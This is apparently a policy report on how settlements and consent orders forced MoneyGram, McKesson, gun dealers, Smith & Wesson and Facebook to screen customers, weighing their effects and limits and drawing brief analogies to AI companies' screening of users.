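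In November 2018 MoneyGram settled the alleged breaches of both the FTC order and the deferred prosecution agreement with a single payment of $125 million. The Justice Department said fraudsters had received at least that much during the 18-month software failure, and the payment covered nothing for the earlier years. But MoneyGram earned only the fees on those transfers. In 2009 it charged $60 to send $1,000 from the United States to Canada. At that rate, $125 million in transfers would have brought in about $7.5 million, part of which went to agents, so the payment was many times what the company earned from that fraud.

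That comparison leaves out the income MoneyGram protected by keeping the large chains, including fees on all their honest transfers. Prosecutors could also have revived the criminal charges, the harshest option available, but they extended the agreement by 30 months and added new duties instead. The government had a strong reason to settle again, because a conviction might have closed a company that many honest people used to send money. The FTC later announced more than $115 million in refunds to victims.

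### Whether the orders produced real screening

After the government intervened, both companies had checks that they had previously lacked or not used. ChoicePoint's results are more impressive. It checked the credentials of all its customers and told IT World Canada that it now assumed every detail in an application might be false until another source confirmed it. Its compliance chief said it had passed 43 security and privacy audits in a year, according to Baseline. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan called the company a "role model" for data security and privacy.

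Those endorsements came before the 2008 breach, which shows that a count of successful audits can prove little. But that breach exposed about a twelfth as many people as the first one, and the FTC did not allege that ChoicePoint had again approved fake businesses. The order was only partly responsible for the improvement, since the company had begun rescreening customers and had dropped its small accounts almost a year before it was issued, under pressure from publicity and investigations. The order added a legal duty to keep up the checks after public attention moved on, and a way for the FTC to tighten the terms when a check failed.

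The FTC acknowledged that MoneyGram had made "some enhancements" to its agent oversight and anti-fraud programme as a result of the 2009 order. The company had also removed many small, high-fraud agents. Yet annual fraud complaints rose from about 26,485 in 2012 to 75,628 in 2016. Some of that increase may reflect a growing network or more willingness to complain. But from 2013 to April 2018, fewer than 4% of agents accounted for 84% of complaints, so the company still had a short list of locations to investigate.

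Complaints fell significantly in 2017, after MoneyGram began taking stronger action against large chains while the FTC was investigating its compliance. It had also removed many corrupt agents in early 2009 under pressure from law enforcement, months before the first order. This timing suggests that active scrutiny influenced MoneyGram more than its written duties did.

The replacement order is meant to make MoneyGram pay for lapses without another investigation. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Compensatory Relief and Modified Order for Permanent Injunction* (2018) requires the company to block anyone who has been the subject of a fraud complaint from receiving money. MoneyGram must also refund a victim's transfer and fees if it finds that it or an agent skipped a required step, such as checking the recipient's identification. Under the old order, a careless payout cost the company nothing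 unless the FTC went to court. However, MoneyGram itself reviews the records and decides whether anyone broke the rules.

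## McKesson: limits on pharmacies' opioid orders

McKesson, one of the three companies that distribute most prescription drugs in the United States, entered settlements in 2008, 2017 and 2022 over how it handled pharmacies' opioid orders. Opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but people also misuse them and sell them illegally. Unlike ChoicePoint and MoneyGram, McKesson usually knew who its customers were, because it may sell opioids only to pharmacies and other buyers registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). It had to judge how many pills each buyer could legitimately need. McKesson largely evaded the first settlement's requirements, and the third settlement may be so strict that it keeps medicine from people who need it.

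### The duty to report and the monthly threshold

Federal regulations require a drug distributor to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The distributor must also exercise due diligence to avoid filling them. Congress wrote the duty to detect and report into statute in 2018.

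Neither the statute nor DEA's regulations limit how many pills a pharmacy may order or require distributors to set limits. DEA (2026) confirmed this in a letter to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents state pharmacy regulators.

Many distributors set limits anyway, called thresholds, on how much of one type of drug they will sell to a pharmacy in a given period, usually a month. Suppose a pharmacy has a threshold of 8,000 hydrocodone pills and has bought 7,400 by the 20th. An order for another 1,000 would bring its total to 8,400, so the distributor's software holds the order until someone has looked into it. The threshold replaces a vague judgment about what is unusual with a number that a computer can check, but it restrains sales only if the number is realistic and the distributor acts on it.

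McKesson introduced its first thresholds in 2007, after the DEA moved to revoke the registration of its warehouse in Lakeland, Florida. According to *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff report on opioid sales in West Virginia, McKesson set the same threshold for every class of customer, 8,000 doses a month for each of four drugs. An order above the threshold was supposed to start a review that could lead to a visit to the pharmacy, but the policy did not tell staff to block the order.

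That year McKesson shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to Sav-Rite No. 1, a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. This was more per day than the threshold allowed per month. McKesson told the DEA that it had reviewed all its customers under the programme, but it kept sending the pharmacy very large quantities for five months afterwards. The only document in its file on the pharmacy was a declaration by the owner that the pharmacy filled only legitimate prescriptions.

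### The 2008 settlement

In May 2008 McKesson agreed to pay $13.25 million in civil penalties without admitting liability. According to the Department of Justice's *McKesson Corporation Agrees to Pay More than $13 Million to Settle Claims* (2008), three of its distribution centres had filled hundreds of suspicious orders from pharmacies that supplied illegal internet sellers, which provided hydrocodone to people without a valid prescription. DEA officials had warned McKesson about these sales at a meeting in September 2005. The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each failure to report, so the payment equalled the maximum for 1,325 such failures.

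McKesson also signed an administrative agreement with the DEA and introduced a Controlled Substance Monitoring Program. Each pharmacy now had its own monthly threshold for each type of drug, and for the first time the software blocked any order that exceeded it. The pharmacy could not buy more of that type of drug until the following month. McKesson's staff had to ask the pharmacy why it had reached its threshold and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, pass the case to more senior reviewers.

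### How McKesson avoided its own thresholds

From June 2008 to May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado and reported 16 of them as suspicious, or one in 100,000. All 16 related to one recently terminated customer. DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017) sets out the government's account of how the distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, kept the number so low:

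- It raised a pharmacy's threshold when the pharmacy asked.
- It sometimes raised a threshold without a request, when it saw that a pharmacy was about to reach it.
- It set some thresholds so high at the start that the pharmacy would never exceed them.

If the thresholds were set high enough, the blocking software could work as designed without stopping any orders. Most of the Colorado orders were presumably routine, so a low rate of reports does not by itself prove evasion. But the same pattern appeared in Methuen, Massachusetts, where a distribution centre processed thousands of oxycodone and hydrocodone orders more than ten times the average size and reported none of them, according to DEA (2017).

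In West Virginia, McKesson sent the DEA no suspicious order reports until August 1, 2013, then sent more than 10,000 by December 2017. Also in 2013, the DEA served the company with a warrant and a subpoena for records from Aurora, and McKesson overhauled its monitoring programme. Like MoneyGram, McKesson seems to have responded more to active investigators than to its earlier promises.

McKesson's screening of pharmacies could be ineffective, as its dealings with Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock, West Virginia, show. McKesson had dropped the pharmacy for what it called compliance reasons. When the pharmacy reapplied in 2010, McKesson accepted it without considering that history. The pharmacy's new hydrocodone threshold was 31 times the level at which McKesson asked new customers for an explanation in its own questionnaire.

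The House Energy and Commerce Committee staff warned that their case studies might not represent the distributors' conduct in general. But McKesson's competitor Cardinal Health also set an inflated threshold. In June 2008 it raised one pharmacy's hydrocodone threshold five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses a month, and recorded no reason. The pharmacy never reached that threshold in the nearly three years it was in effect.

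The DEA was in a position to notice all this because distributors and manufacturers report their sales of controlled substances to its ARCOS database, which receives about 90 million transactions a year. Before 2010 the agency mainly used the data to strengthen cases against targets it had found by other means, partly because errors and technical limits made the database hard to search. In 2006 it had two investigators in all of West Virginia for diversion, the leakage of legal drugs into illegal use. The 2008 settlement therefore depended heavily on McKesson to report itself.

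### The 2017 settlement

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, a record at the time and more than 11 times the first penalty. It also had to stop selling controlled substances from distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida, in stages over several years. McKesson (2017) announced that it had settled to move beyond disagreements about whether it had complied with the rules, but in the agreement it acknowledged failing to identify or report certain orders that it should have detected as suspicious.

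The new compliance terms ran for five years. They barred the sales department from making the final decision on thresholds, required regular audits, and set penalties in advance for breaking the terms. McKesson also had to hire an independent monitor, the first in a civil settlement under the Controlled Substances Act.

By then nearly nine years had passed since the first settlement, and nearly four since the period covered by the Colorado figures. During that time, federal enforcement had weakened. The DEA can immediately suspend the registration of a pharmacy, doctor or distributor that poses an imminent danger. It issued 58 such suspensions in the 2011 fiscal year and five in 2015.

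### A buyer with several suppliers

Even an honest distributor with realistic thresholds can miss a pharmacy that buys too much, because a threshold limits only what one company sells. If three distributors each set a threshold of 8,000 pills a month and a pharmacy buys 7,500 from each, it receives 22,500 pills a month without exceeding any threshold. Each distributor sees only its own orders, which stay about the same every month. Analyzing its own sales more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the pharmacy's other purchases are in competitors' records.

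Pharmacies can legally buy from several distributors. DEA officials told a task force of pharmacy regulators that no rule prevents it, according to NABP's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025). A distributor therefore cannot treat a pharmacy's use of a second supplier as proof of wrongdoing.

Family Discount Pharmacy was in Mount Gay-Shamrock, a West Virginia community of 1,779 residents. Cardinal Health sold it more than 6 million doses of hydrocodone between 2006 and 2012. McKesson sold it more than 5.9 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone during six of the years between 2006 and 2014. The pharmacy was each company's largest West Virginia buyer of these drugs. Both companies had ample reason for concern from their own sales figures, but neither could see the pharmacy's total purchases.

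A pharmacy can also switch suppliers. The House staff found that when one distributor dropped a suspect pharmacy, another often began supplying it. The second company might investigate less thoroughly, or ignore what it found.

### The national settlement

McKesson's third agreement also bound its two main competitors, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). Together the three companies controlled about 85% of the US drug supply, according to the House report. States and local governments had sued them over their part in the opioid epidemic. In 2021 the companies proposed a settlement in which McKesson would pay $7.9 billion of a total of about $20.7 billion over 18 years, according to FreightWaves' *Drug distributors propose wide-ranging opioid settlement*. The final agreement followed in 2022.

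The settlement's rules on how the companies must do business, set out in an exhibit titled *Injunctive Relief* (2022), last ten years. Each company calculates its own thresholds for each pharmacy and type of drug, mainly with a statistical model that must take into account the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of other pharmacies in the region. The company must block any order that it reports for exceeding a threshold and send the reports to every state that wants them.

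Several rules deal directly with the methods the government described in Colorado:

| Earlier practice | Rule in the national settlement |
|---|---|
| Raising a threshold before the pharmacy reached it | The distributor may not warn a pharmacy that it is close to a threshold or suggest that it ask for more |
| Raising a threshold on request | Compliance staff must review three months of the pharmacy's dispensing data and record their reasons |
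| Starting with a threshold too high to reach | A statistical model normally sets the threshold, and a monitor reviews the method every year |

The settlement bars sales staff from taking part in setting thresholds. Their pay may not include a bonus tied solely to controlled substances, and it may not be reduced because the company cuts off a pharmacy. These pay rules remove a reason for sales staff to argue for a suspicious customer, which a written policy alone would not do. The distributors must also visit some pharmacies without notice. AmerisourceBergen told its customers that it used to announce these visits in advance.

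McKesson already had many of the controls that the national settlement required. It had blocked orders above its thresholds since 2008 and had used more sophisticated statistics to set them since 2013. The settlement took effect at about the time the five-year terms from 2017 ran out, so it mainly kept McKesson's controls in force and applied similar ones to its competitors. A company that refuses an order is less likely to lose the customer to a competitor bound by the same rules.

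### How the shared clearinghouse works

The main new element is a clearinghouse, a shared database that an outside contractor runs and the three distributors pay for. Each distributor reports to it every sale of a prescription drug, controlled or not, with the product, date, quantity and customer. The clearinghouse adds up a pharmacy's orders from all participating distributors and shows each distributor the total, but not which competitor sold what. In the example above, McKesson would see that the pharmacy had bought 22,500 pills, 7,500 of them from McKesson. The distributors may use the information only to prevent diversion.

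The distributors must also notify the clearinghouse within five business days of cutting off or rejecting a pharmacy because of concerns about diversion. If another distributor sells that pharmacy only controlled substances, it must consider cutting the pharmacy off too and record its reasons if it decides not to.

State officials can search the database without limit, so they can see data from all three companies and need not rely on the DEA, whose own national database had failed to prompt action in West Virginia.

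The clearinghouse has three significant weaknesses:

- A distributor that sees a high total does not have to lower its threshold. It must only "consider" including other companies' sales when it sets one.
- Smaller distributors do not have to take part unless they join through a settlement of their own. The states promised to make participation a condition of settlements with national pharmacy chains in which at least ten states join.
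- In a later phase, the clearinghouse could set a common threshold for each pharmacy and check orders before shipment. Each distributor can refuse to join this phase, or leave it at any time.

The common threshold would address split purchases most completely, because it would limit a pharmacy's total purchases instead of each company's sales to it. The settlement leaves that step to companies that would lose sales by taking it. The distributors must contribute $39 million to the clearinghouse over ten years, about 0.2% of the sum they proposed to pay in 2021.

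### Who can see a breach now

In March 2023 Michael Bresnick, a former federal prosecutor, became the monitor for all three distributors, according to *Michael Bresnick Named Independent Compliance Monitor Under National Opioid Settlement* (2023), an announcement by his law firm, Venable. The term is five years. Each year the monitor reviews a sample of customer files, including files on pharmacies that asked for higher thresholds and on orders that a distributor shipped even though they exceeded a threshold. The monitor picks the files from lists that the distributors supply. Together the distributors pay up to $3 million a year for this work, or up to $5 million if arbitrators approve.

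The monitor reports only to the distributor concerned and to a committee of states, which initially consisted of Connecticut, Florida, New York, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. Distributors can mark the material they provide as confidential. If someone requests the reports under a freedom of information law, the distributors normally get ten days' notice and can object.

As of December 2026, neither the monitor nor the clearinghouse appears to have published a report. An undated McKesson page about its monitoring programme still describes the clearinghouse's benefits in the future tense, which is weak evidence of a delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether the clearinghouse has exposed any split purchases, how often the companies have broken the rules or whether less medicine reaches the illegal market. The committee of states can judge compliance, but the public cannot check whether it does.

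A state that suspects a breach sends a notice to the committee, which can pass it to the monitor. The company then has 30 days to respond, followed by a meeting, a decision by the monitor and a plan to correct the problem. At the normal pace, about five months pass before the company must start carrying out the plan. States have agreed to complete this process before going to court, unless there is an immediate threat to public health or safety. Unlike the 2017 agreement, the rules do not fix a penalty in advance.

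They also excuse a distributor that ships a suspicious order because of a computer error, as long as it reports the error within five business days of discovering it. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that failed to notice a broken system for 18 months, as MoneyGram did, could still use the exemption. The exemption encourages prompt reporting but gives the company little reason to test its software often.

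The monitor's term ends in 2028, about four years before the rules expire. The states and the companies must discuss how to enforce the rules once the term ends. If they cannot agree, the monitor's part in the process ends.

### The cost to legitimate patients

Strict limits can also block legitimate orders. The best-documented complaints concern buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat addiction to other opioids. Patients who cannot get it may relapse, and interrupting treatment can be fatal.

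In September 2025 NABP assembled a task force of pharmacy regulators, who agreed that distributors' thresholds were often too low for pharmacies to meet patients' needs. Distributors sometimes rejected orders without explanation, and pharmacies did not know how to ask for more. A letter in the papers of the California State Board of Pharmacy (2025) mentions multiple reports of distributors delaying or suspending orders for addiction medicines because of the settlement. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises US lawmakers, noted reports that thresholds had made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine and fill prescriptions for it.

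None of these sources gives the number of refused orders or of patients who went without medication, so the scale of the harm is unknown. The complaints are still credible because they come from several sources and describe effects the rules would be expected to have. They are also some of the only public evidence that the distributors are enforcing their thresholds.

The settlement forbids distributors to tell a pharmacy its thresholds or how they calculate them. This stops a dishonest pharmacy from ordering just below the limit, but it also keeps an honest one from knowing how many new patients it can accept. A statistical model may flag a sudden rise in a pharmacy's orders as possible diversion when the cause is that a nearby competitor has closed or a local doctor has begun treating addiction. But a distributor cannot simply accept such an explanation. Family Discount Pharmacy told Cardinal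 Health at least three times that it needed more controlled drugs because another pharmacy had closed.

Pharmacies also refuse patients to avoid attracting attention. Distributors look for what the settlement calls "red flags", such as a high share of cash payments, patients from far away or a high ratio of risky drugs to ordinary ones. According to the task force, some pharmacies have responded by refusing cash for buprenorphine, turning away people who live too far away or requiring patients to move all their prescriptions to the same pharmacy. Some may order more ordinary drugs to lower the ratio, which a dishonest pharmacy could do just as easily.

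Some of this caution goes further than the settlement requires. The settlement's test for distant patients covers only a list of "highly diverted" drugs, which does not include buprenorphine. But the wording could confuse readers, because another test treats buprenorphine as a high-risk product when it is sold without naloxone, an ingredient that discourages misuse. The test for cash payments covers all controlled substances, including buprenorphine.

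Distributors answer that they are doing what they agreed to do. In a presentation to California's pharmacy board, Cardinal Health (2024) listed thresholds and the blocking of suspicious orders among the settlement's requirements. This defense is only partly convincing, because the companies must have thresholds but choose the levels themselves and can raise them for a pharmacy that documents its need. In 2023 the DEA and the federal health department asked distributors to check that their thresholds did not delay treatment.

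The companies have little reason to be generous, because a distributor that ships too much risks another lawsuit, while one that refuses a legitimate order usually loses only a sale. The monitor's work has the same bias, since it samples orders that distributors shipped above a threshold but does not similarly review legitimate orders that they blocked. The clearinghouse could make a mistake more damaging, because if one company wrongly cuts off a pharmacy, the other two may become suspicious of it.

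NABP's task force recommended a separate, faster review of requests to raise thresholds for addiction medicines. This would not require looser limits on oxycodone. The task force also wanted regulators to consider exempting buprenorphine from suspicious order reports, and a bill in Congress would do so temporarily. Pharmacies and patients are not parties to the settlement and cannot enforce or amend it, and state pharmacy boards cannot enforce it either. The task force therefore proposed asking the states' attorneys general to reconsider the terms.

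## New York City's gun dealers: sales supervised by a special master

The public cannot yet tell whether McKesson's rules have kept opioids out of the illegal market. There is better evidence about New York City's settlements with out-of-state gun dealers. Guns carry serial numbers, so when police recover one from a suspect, federal investigators can often trace it to the shop that first sold it. Researchers used police and sales records to estimate whether fewer guns from the supervised shops ended up in New York crime.

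### The suits and the undercover purchases

US law bars felons and some other people from buying guns, and licensed dealers must run a background check on each buyer. One way around the check is a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record fills in the forms and buys the gun for another person. Over two years, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses dealers, found straw purchases in half of its trafficking investigations, and these purchases accounted for 26,000 guns.

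In May 2006 the city sued 15 dealers in Georgia, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia, and in December it sued 12 more, arguing that their illegal sales had created a public nuisance in New York. It had picked the dealers partly from ATF's trace records, but federal legislation kept it from using the latest records, and its New York data ended in 2002. The city therefore sent private investigators with hidden cameras to stage obvious straw purchases, and it sued only dealers that went through with the sale.

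Accounts differ on how many shops refused. Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal court in Brooklyn put the share at about a third, while Fox News (2015) reported that most did. Some shops explained that they refused because the sale would be an illegal straw purchase, which shows that shop staff could recognise one. A single failed test does not prove a habit, but in *City of New York v. A-1 Jewelry & Pawn, Inc.* Weinstein also considered earlier trafficking prosecutions of some dealers' customers, including at least eight involving Adventure Outdoors, a Georgia shop.

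The evidence of illegal sales also allowed the suits to proceed. In 2005 Congress had barred most lawsuits against gun sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products, but it made an exception for sellers that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a gun-sales statute. Weinstein held that the city's claims fell within that exception.

### What the dealers accepted

Two Georgia shops owned by the same family settled within two months. Greg Driggers, who owned one of them, denied wrongdoing but said the city's offer "was hard to turn down", according to The New York Sun's *In 'Unprecedented' Deal, City To Oversee Georgia Gun Dealerships*. The shops accepted a court-appointed special master, and in return the city dropped its claim for damages and agreed to pay for the supervision.

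The special master could read the shops' records, install video cameras and carry out undercover checks. Supervision lasted three years, and any violation restarted that period. Fines rose with repeated breaches.

These powers addressed a weakness in MoneyGram's order, which relied heavily on the company's own data. Even if a dealer falsified its files, its staff could not easily tell which customers were testers. The city paid the special master, who therefore had no financial reason to please the dealers, unlike an assessor hired by the company being assessed.

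Twelve of the 27 dealers had agreed to monitoring by the time of Weinstein's 2007 ruling. The last settlement came in September 2008, when Bob Moates' Sport Shop in Virginia signed about two weeks after its scheduled trial date. The settlement's terms were milder, and Weinstein (2008) approved and published them in *City of New York v. Bob Moates' Sport Shop, Inc*.

| Term | Georgia shops, 2006 | Bob Moates, 2008 |
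|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Special master | Outside auditor, once a year |
| Undercover checks | Yes | None specified |
| Length | Three years, restarting after a violation | Three years |
| Penalty for a breach | Escalating fines | None specified |
| Who paid for supervision | The city | A partnership of Walmart and a group of mayors |

Moates still accepted duties that went beyond federal law. The law lets a dealer complete a sale if a background check gets no answer within three business days, but Moates agreed to refuse such sales. The shop also had to film every gun sale and keep a computerised log of trace requests. The log would flag a customer whose earlier purchase police had traced, although Moates could still sell to that customer after obtaining a signed declaration. The city had to drop its case permanently within ten business days, long before the first audit could show whether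 the shop was complying.

Some dealers never consented. Adventure Outdoors countersued for $400 million, then declined to go to trial in July 2010. Venugopal (2010) reported in *No Trial For Georgia Gun Dealer* that it then stood to become the 21st dealer under outside supervision. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld default judgments against Adventure Outdoors and another dealer but vacated the injunctions as too vague and too broad. The city had obtained detailed duties more easily from dealers that consented than from those it defeated in court.

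It is unclear whether the special master ever fined a dealer or restarted its three-year term.

### The evaluation

Daniel Webster and Jon Vernick, gun-policy researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published their evaluation of the settlements in 2013. Webster later summarised it as a paid expert for Philadelphia, which was also suing gun shops. According to his *Expert Report* (Webster, 2025), 24 dealers settled, and the researchers obtained electronic sales records from ten of them. They also had New York police records of guns recovered from suspects and crime scenes. The probability that police in New York would later recover a gun sold by these ten dealers fell by 82%.

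If ten of every 1,000 guns the shops sold had previously ended up with New York police, fewer than two would have after the change. Because this is a rate per gun sold, a shop could not improve it merely by selling fewer guns to the same mix of customers.

Data from the lawsuit make it less likely that the drop simply continued an old decline. Six dealers still fighting the first suit in 2007 had averaged 5.6 traced guns each per year in New York from 1994 to 2002, with no detectable trend. If the ten dealers in the evaluation had similar numbers, they would have supplied about 56 traced guns a year before the settlements and about ten afterwards, assuming steady sales. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

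One better reason for caution is that the ten dealers may not represent all 24, because shops that kept electronic records and shared them with researchers may have been better run. Another is that a gun sold in 2008 would have had less time to reach a New York crime scene by 2011 than one sold in 2003, so a fair comparison has to follow both for the same period after sale. This matters because guns that police recover in crimes in Pennsylvania were sold seven years earlier on average. Webster does not state in the summary how long the study followed each gun or whether it had a comparison group of unsupervised dealers.

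Webster charged Philadelphia $600 an hour and was arguing for similar supervision there. The evaluation came more than a decade earlier, so the fee cannot have influenced the original result, but the fee is a reason to treat the brief summary with some care.

### Publicity, closures and other explanations

The ten dealers went through an undercover operation, a lawsuit, hostile news coverage and a settlement in quick succession. The 82% figure measures the combined effect of all of these, so the special master's share could be much smaller.

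Publicity can have a large effect even without a settlement or a monitor. A gun shop in the Milwaukee area once had more crime guns traced to it than any other dealer in the country. Within days of news reports about this ranking, its owners stopped selling the cheap handguns that criminals favoured. Webster counted the shop's guns that police recovered from someone other than the buyer within a year of sale, a common sign of a straw purchase. The number fell by 66%. It fell by 48% even for the more expensive models the shop still sold, so the shop had probably become more careful about its customers too.

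The improvement did not last. Soon after Congress restricted the release of ATF's trace data in 2003, the number of such guns from the shop rose by 203%. A special master keeps supervising after reporters lose interest, which could help the change last, at least until the term ends. The ten dealers' figures would be more informative if they showed whether the rate rose again after three years.

Not every dealer in New York's suits changed its sales practices in response to publicity. Representatives of Adventure Outdoors and of Patriot, a Virginia dealer, testified that theirs had not changed in any relevant way.

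A one-time penalty may also have little effect without later checks. In 2016 ATF found that Delia's Gun Shop in Philadelphia had knowingly made a straw sale, fined it and temporarily suspended its licence. According to Webster, the shop sold 49 guns between January 2018 and January 2024 to at least 19 people whom prosecutors charged over those purchases. Webster recommended putting Delia's under a special master for at least five years and randomly testing its staff. In May 2026 the City of Philadelphia (2026) announced settlements with gun shops in its straw-purchase litigation, and the terms vary by shop.

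Dealer closures are a less convincing explanation, because closing one shop does not lower the rate for those still selling. Closures could matter if the worst of the ten shops closed or shrank, leaving the better ones to make most later sales. Separate results for each dealer would show whether this happened.

### Whether buyers went to other shops

Even if supervision caused the entire 82% drop, traffickers may have bought their guns elsewhere. The evaluation followed only guns from the settling dealers, so it would have missed a straw buyer who failed to buy a gun in one Georgia shop and succeeded in the next. New York police records also could not show whether guns from the supervised shops went to criminals in Atlanta or Cleveland.

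Studies of whole cities are better at detecting this displacement. In Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, suspect dealers faced undercover operations and lawsuits but no court supervision. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) counted crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale, whichever dealer had sold them. If buyers had changed shops, the total would have stayed about the same.

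In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). It declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary, and comparison cities had no changes coinciding with those in Chicago and Detroit. Webster inferred that other dealers in the Chicago and Detroit areas had become more careful after seeing the crackdown. In Milwaukee, the flow of new trafficked guns to criminals across the city fell by 44% after the shop changed its policy, so other dealers did not make up the difference.

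Straw buyers may find it hard to switch shops because they need one that will overlook signs of a straw purchase. In a small survey of people active in Baltimore's underground gun market, nearly a third said they knew of shops whose staff would allow straw purchases or sell guns off the books. Finding another such shop takes time, and a stranger there risks refusal or arrest. The three cities had different outcomes and are too few to predict what happened among dealers in five states, but they make it unlikely that displacement cancelled the whole effect.

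### Smith & Wesson's promise to control its dealers

New York settled with each shop separately, whereas six years earlier the federal government had tried to reach thousands of shops through a manufacturer. On March 17, 2000, Smith & Wesson, the largest US handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several local governments that had sued the gun industry. The administration had threatened to support a class action by the country's public housing authorities.

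Smith & Wesson promised to sell only to authorised dealers and distributors that accepted a code of conduct, according to a summary by the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The White House (2000) said the company also had to act against dealers that sold disproportionate numbers of crime guns. A five-member commission would oversee the agreement, with two members from local governments and one each from the states, ATF and Smith & Wesson. The commission could require the company to stop supplying a dealer.

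The design made sense because a manufacturer can cut off a careless shop without first proving a crime. But the terms depended on about 22,000 retailers that stocked the company's products and had not taken part in the talks. They could accept the code or replace Smith & Wesson guns with another brand.

Smith & Wesson was the only large manufacturer to sign the agreement. Glock joined the talks in February but left in early March, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. The National Rifle Association (NRA) called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest", and gun owners and some dealers boycotted Smith & Wesson. NRA-ILA (2000), the association's lobbying arm, objected that the code would force dealers to carry insurance that mainly benefited plaintiffs' lawyers and would expose them to hundreds of new lawsuits.

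The government tried to offset the lost business. The day after the signing, Housing Secretary Andrew Cuomo said he would direct 3,200 public housing authorities to prefer guns from companies that adopted the code (HUD 2000), and he urged mayors to do the same. Government purchases were probably small compared with sales to the public, where buyers were staying away.

Smith & Wesson soon played down what it had promised. In April, the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) summarised the company's interpretation that the agreement mostly codified its existing practices. Dealers had to follow the code only when selling Smith & Wesson products, so a clerk who refused to sell a suspicious customer one of the company's pistols could sell the same customer a Glock without breaching it. The Violence Policy Center, which favours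 gun control, called the settlement a sham.

In May 2001, Smith & Wesson's British owner, Tomkins, sold it to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona company, and a former Smith & Wesson vice-president returned to run it. The Bush administration, which had taken office in January, then abandoned the agreement, according to an update to NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). HUD had not sued Smith & Wesson, so it had no case of its own in which a later official or a judge could enforce the agreement.

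### Why one company's promise was not enough

The boycott weakened the agreement before the change of government did. Smith & Wesson asked retailers to take on costs that its competitors did not impose, and retailers could avoid them by changing suppliers. If only one AI company accepted strict customer screening, it could lose users to an open-weight model in the same way.

New York's dealers also had competitors that had made no such promises, but their position was easier. The city paid for the supervision, and honest customers would notice little more than a camera or an identity check. The sales a shop stood to lose were mainly illegal ones. Each dealer had also signed for itself, so its duties did not depend on persuading anyone else to accept them.

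The national opioid settlement reduced the competitive problem by binding McKesson's main rivals too. Smith & Wesson's agreement might have lasted longer if the other large manufacturers had signed, because dealers would have had few popular brands to switch to. The administration had planned for other manufacturers to join later under the same requirements, but it had no way to make them join.

A statute can bind companies that refuse to sign a consent order. New York State now requires gun makers and sellers to adopt reasonable controls against illegal sales and use, and the city of Rochester has sued Smith & Wesson and three of its competitors under that law. Everytown Law's *Rochester First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the companies failed to use available data to identify the few dealers that sell large or disproportionate numbers of crime guns. Smith & Wesson promised in 2000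 to act on similar information. An order against all four companies would make it harder for dealers to escape the controls by changing brands.

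## Facebook: third-party access to data under a twenty-year order

Smith & Wesson could not make thousands of independent shops follow its rules, but Facebook had far more control over the outside developers who built games, quizzes and other apps for its users. The developers got users' data through a software interface that Facebook ran, so Facebook could record their requests and cut off any developer. AI companies sell access to their models in much the same way. A developer registers, accepts the company's terms and sends requests that the company can log or refuse.

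In 2012 Facebook, now called Meta, accepted a twenty-year FTC order on how it handled users' information, including what third parties could access. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

### How apps reached people who had never installed them

From 2010, Facebook's interface let an app request data about the person who installed it and about that person's friends. Suppose a woman let only her friends see her birthday and the pages she liked. If one of those friends installed a quiz, its developer could collect that information even though she had never used the quiz. She could block this only by changing a separate setting for apps that other people used, which allowed it by default.

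In November 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with deceiving its users. It alleged that Facebook had told users that apps received only the information they needed to work, when apps could get nearly all of a user's data. It also alleged that Facebook had said users could limit information to their friends, although apps their friends used could also read it, and that its "Verified Apps" programme had given apps a badge without checking their security.

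### What the 2012 order required

Facebook settled, and the FTC announced the final order on August 10, 2012. The text is in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, and the law firm Hunton summarised its main terms:

- Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' information. This covered statements about what outsiders could reach.
- It needed a user's express consent before any sharing with outsiders that "materially exceeds" the user's privacy settings.
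- It had to stop outsiders from getting a user's information within 30 days after the user deleted it or closed the account.
- It had to run a comprehensive privacy programme.
- It had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices at the start and then every two years for twenty years.

None of these terms limited the data that developers could receive or required Facebook to check who the developers were. Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted against the order, partly because he doubted that it clearly covered misleading statements about what apps did with data.

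Any control over developers therefore had to come from the privacy programme. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), Facebook had to put someone in charge of it, identify foreseeable risks that people would misuse the data, and design and test "reasonable controls" against them. The order left Facebook to decide which controls were reasonable.

Some members of the public wanted a fine, and the FTC (2012) replied that the law allowed one only for a later breach of the order. The privacy group EPIC had asked the FTC to publish the assessments as fully as possible, and the commissioners adopted the order unchanged (EPIC, *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*).

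### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it. Kogan also obtained data on their friends, for a total of up to 87 million people, and passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

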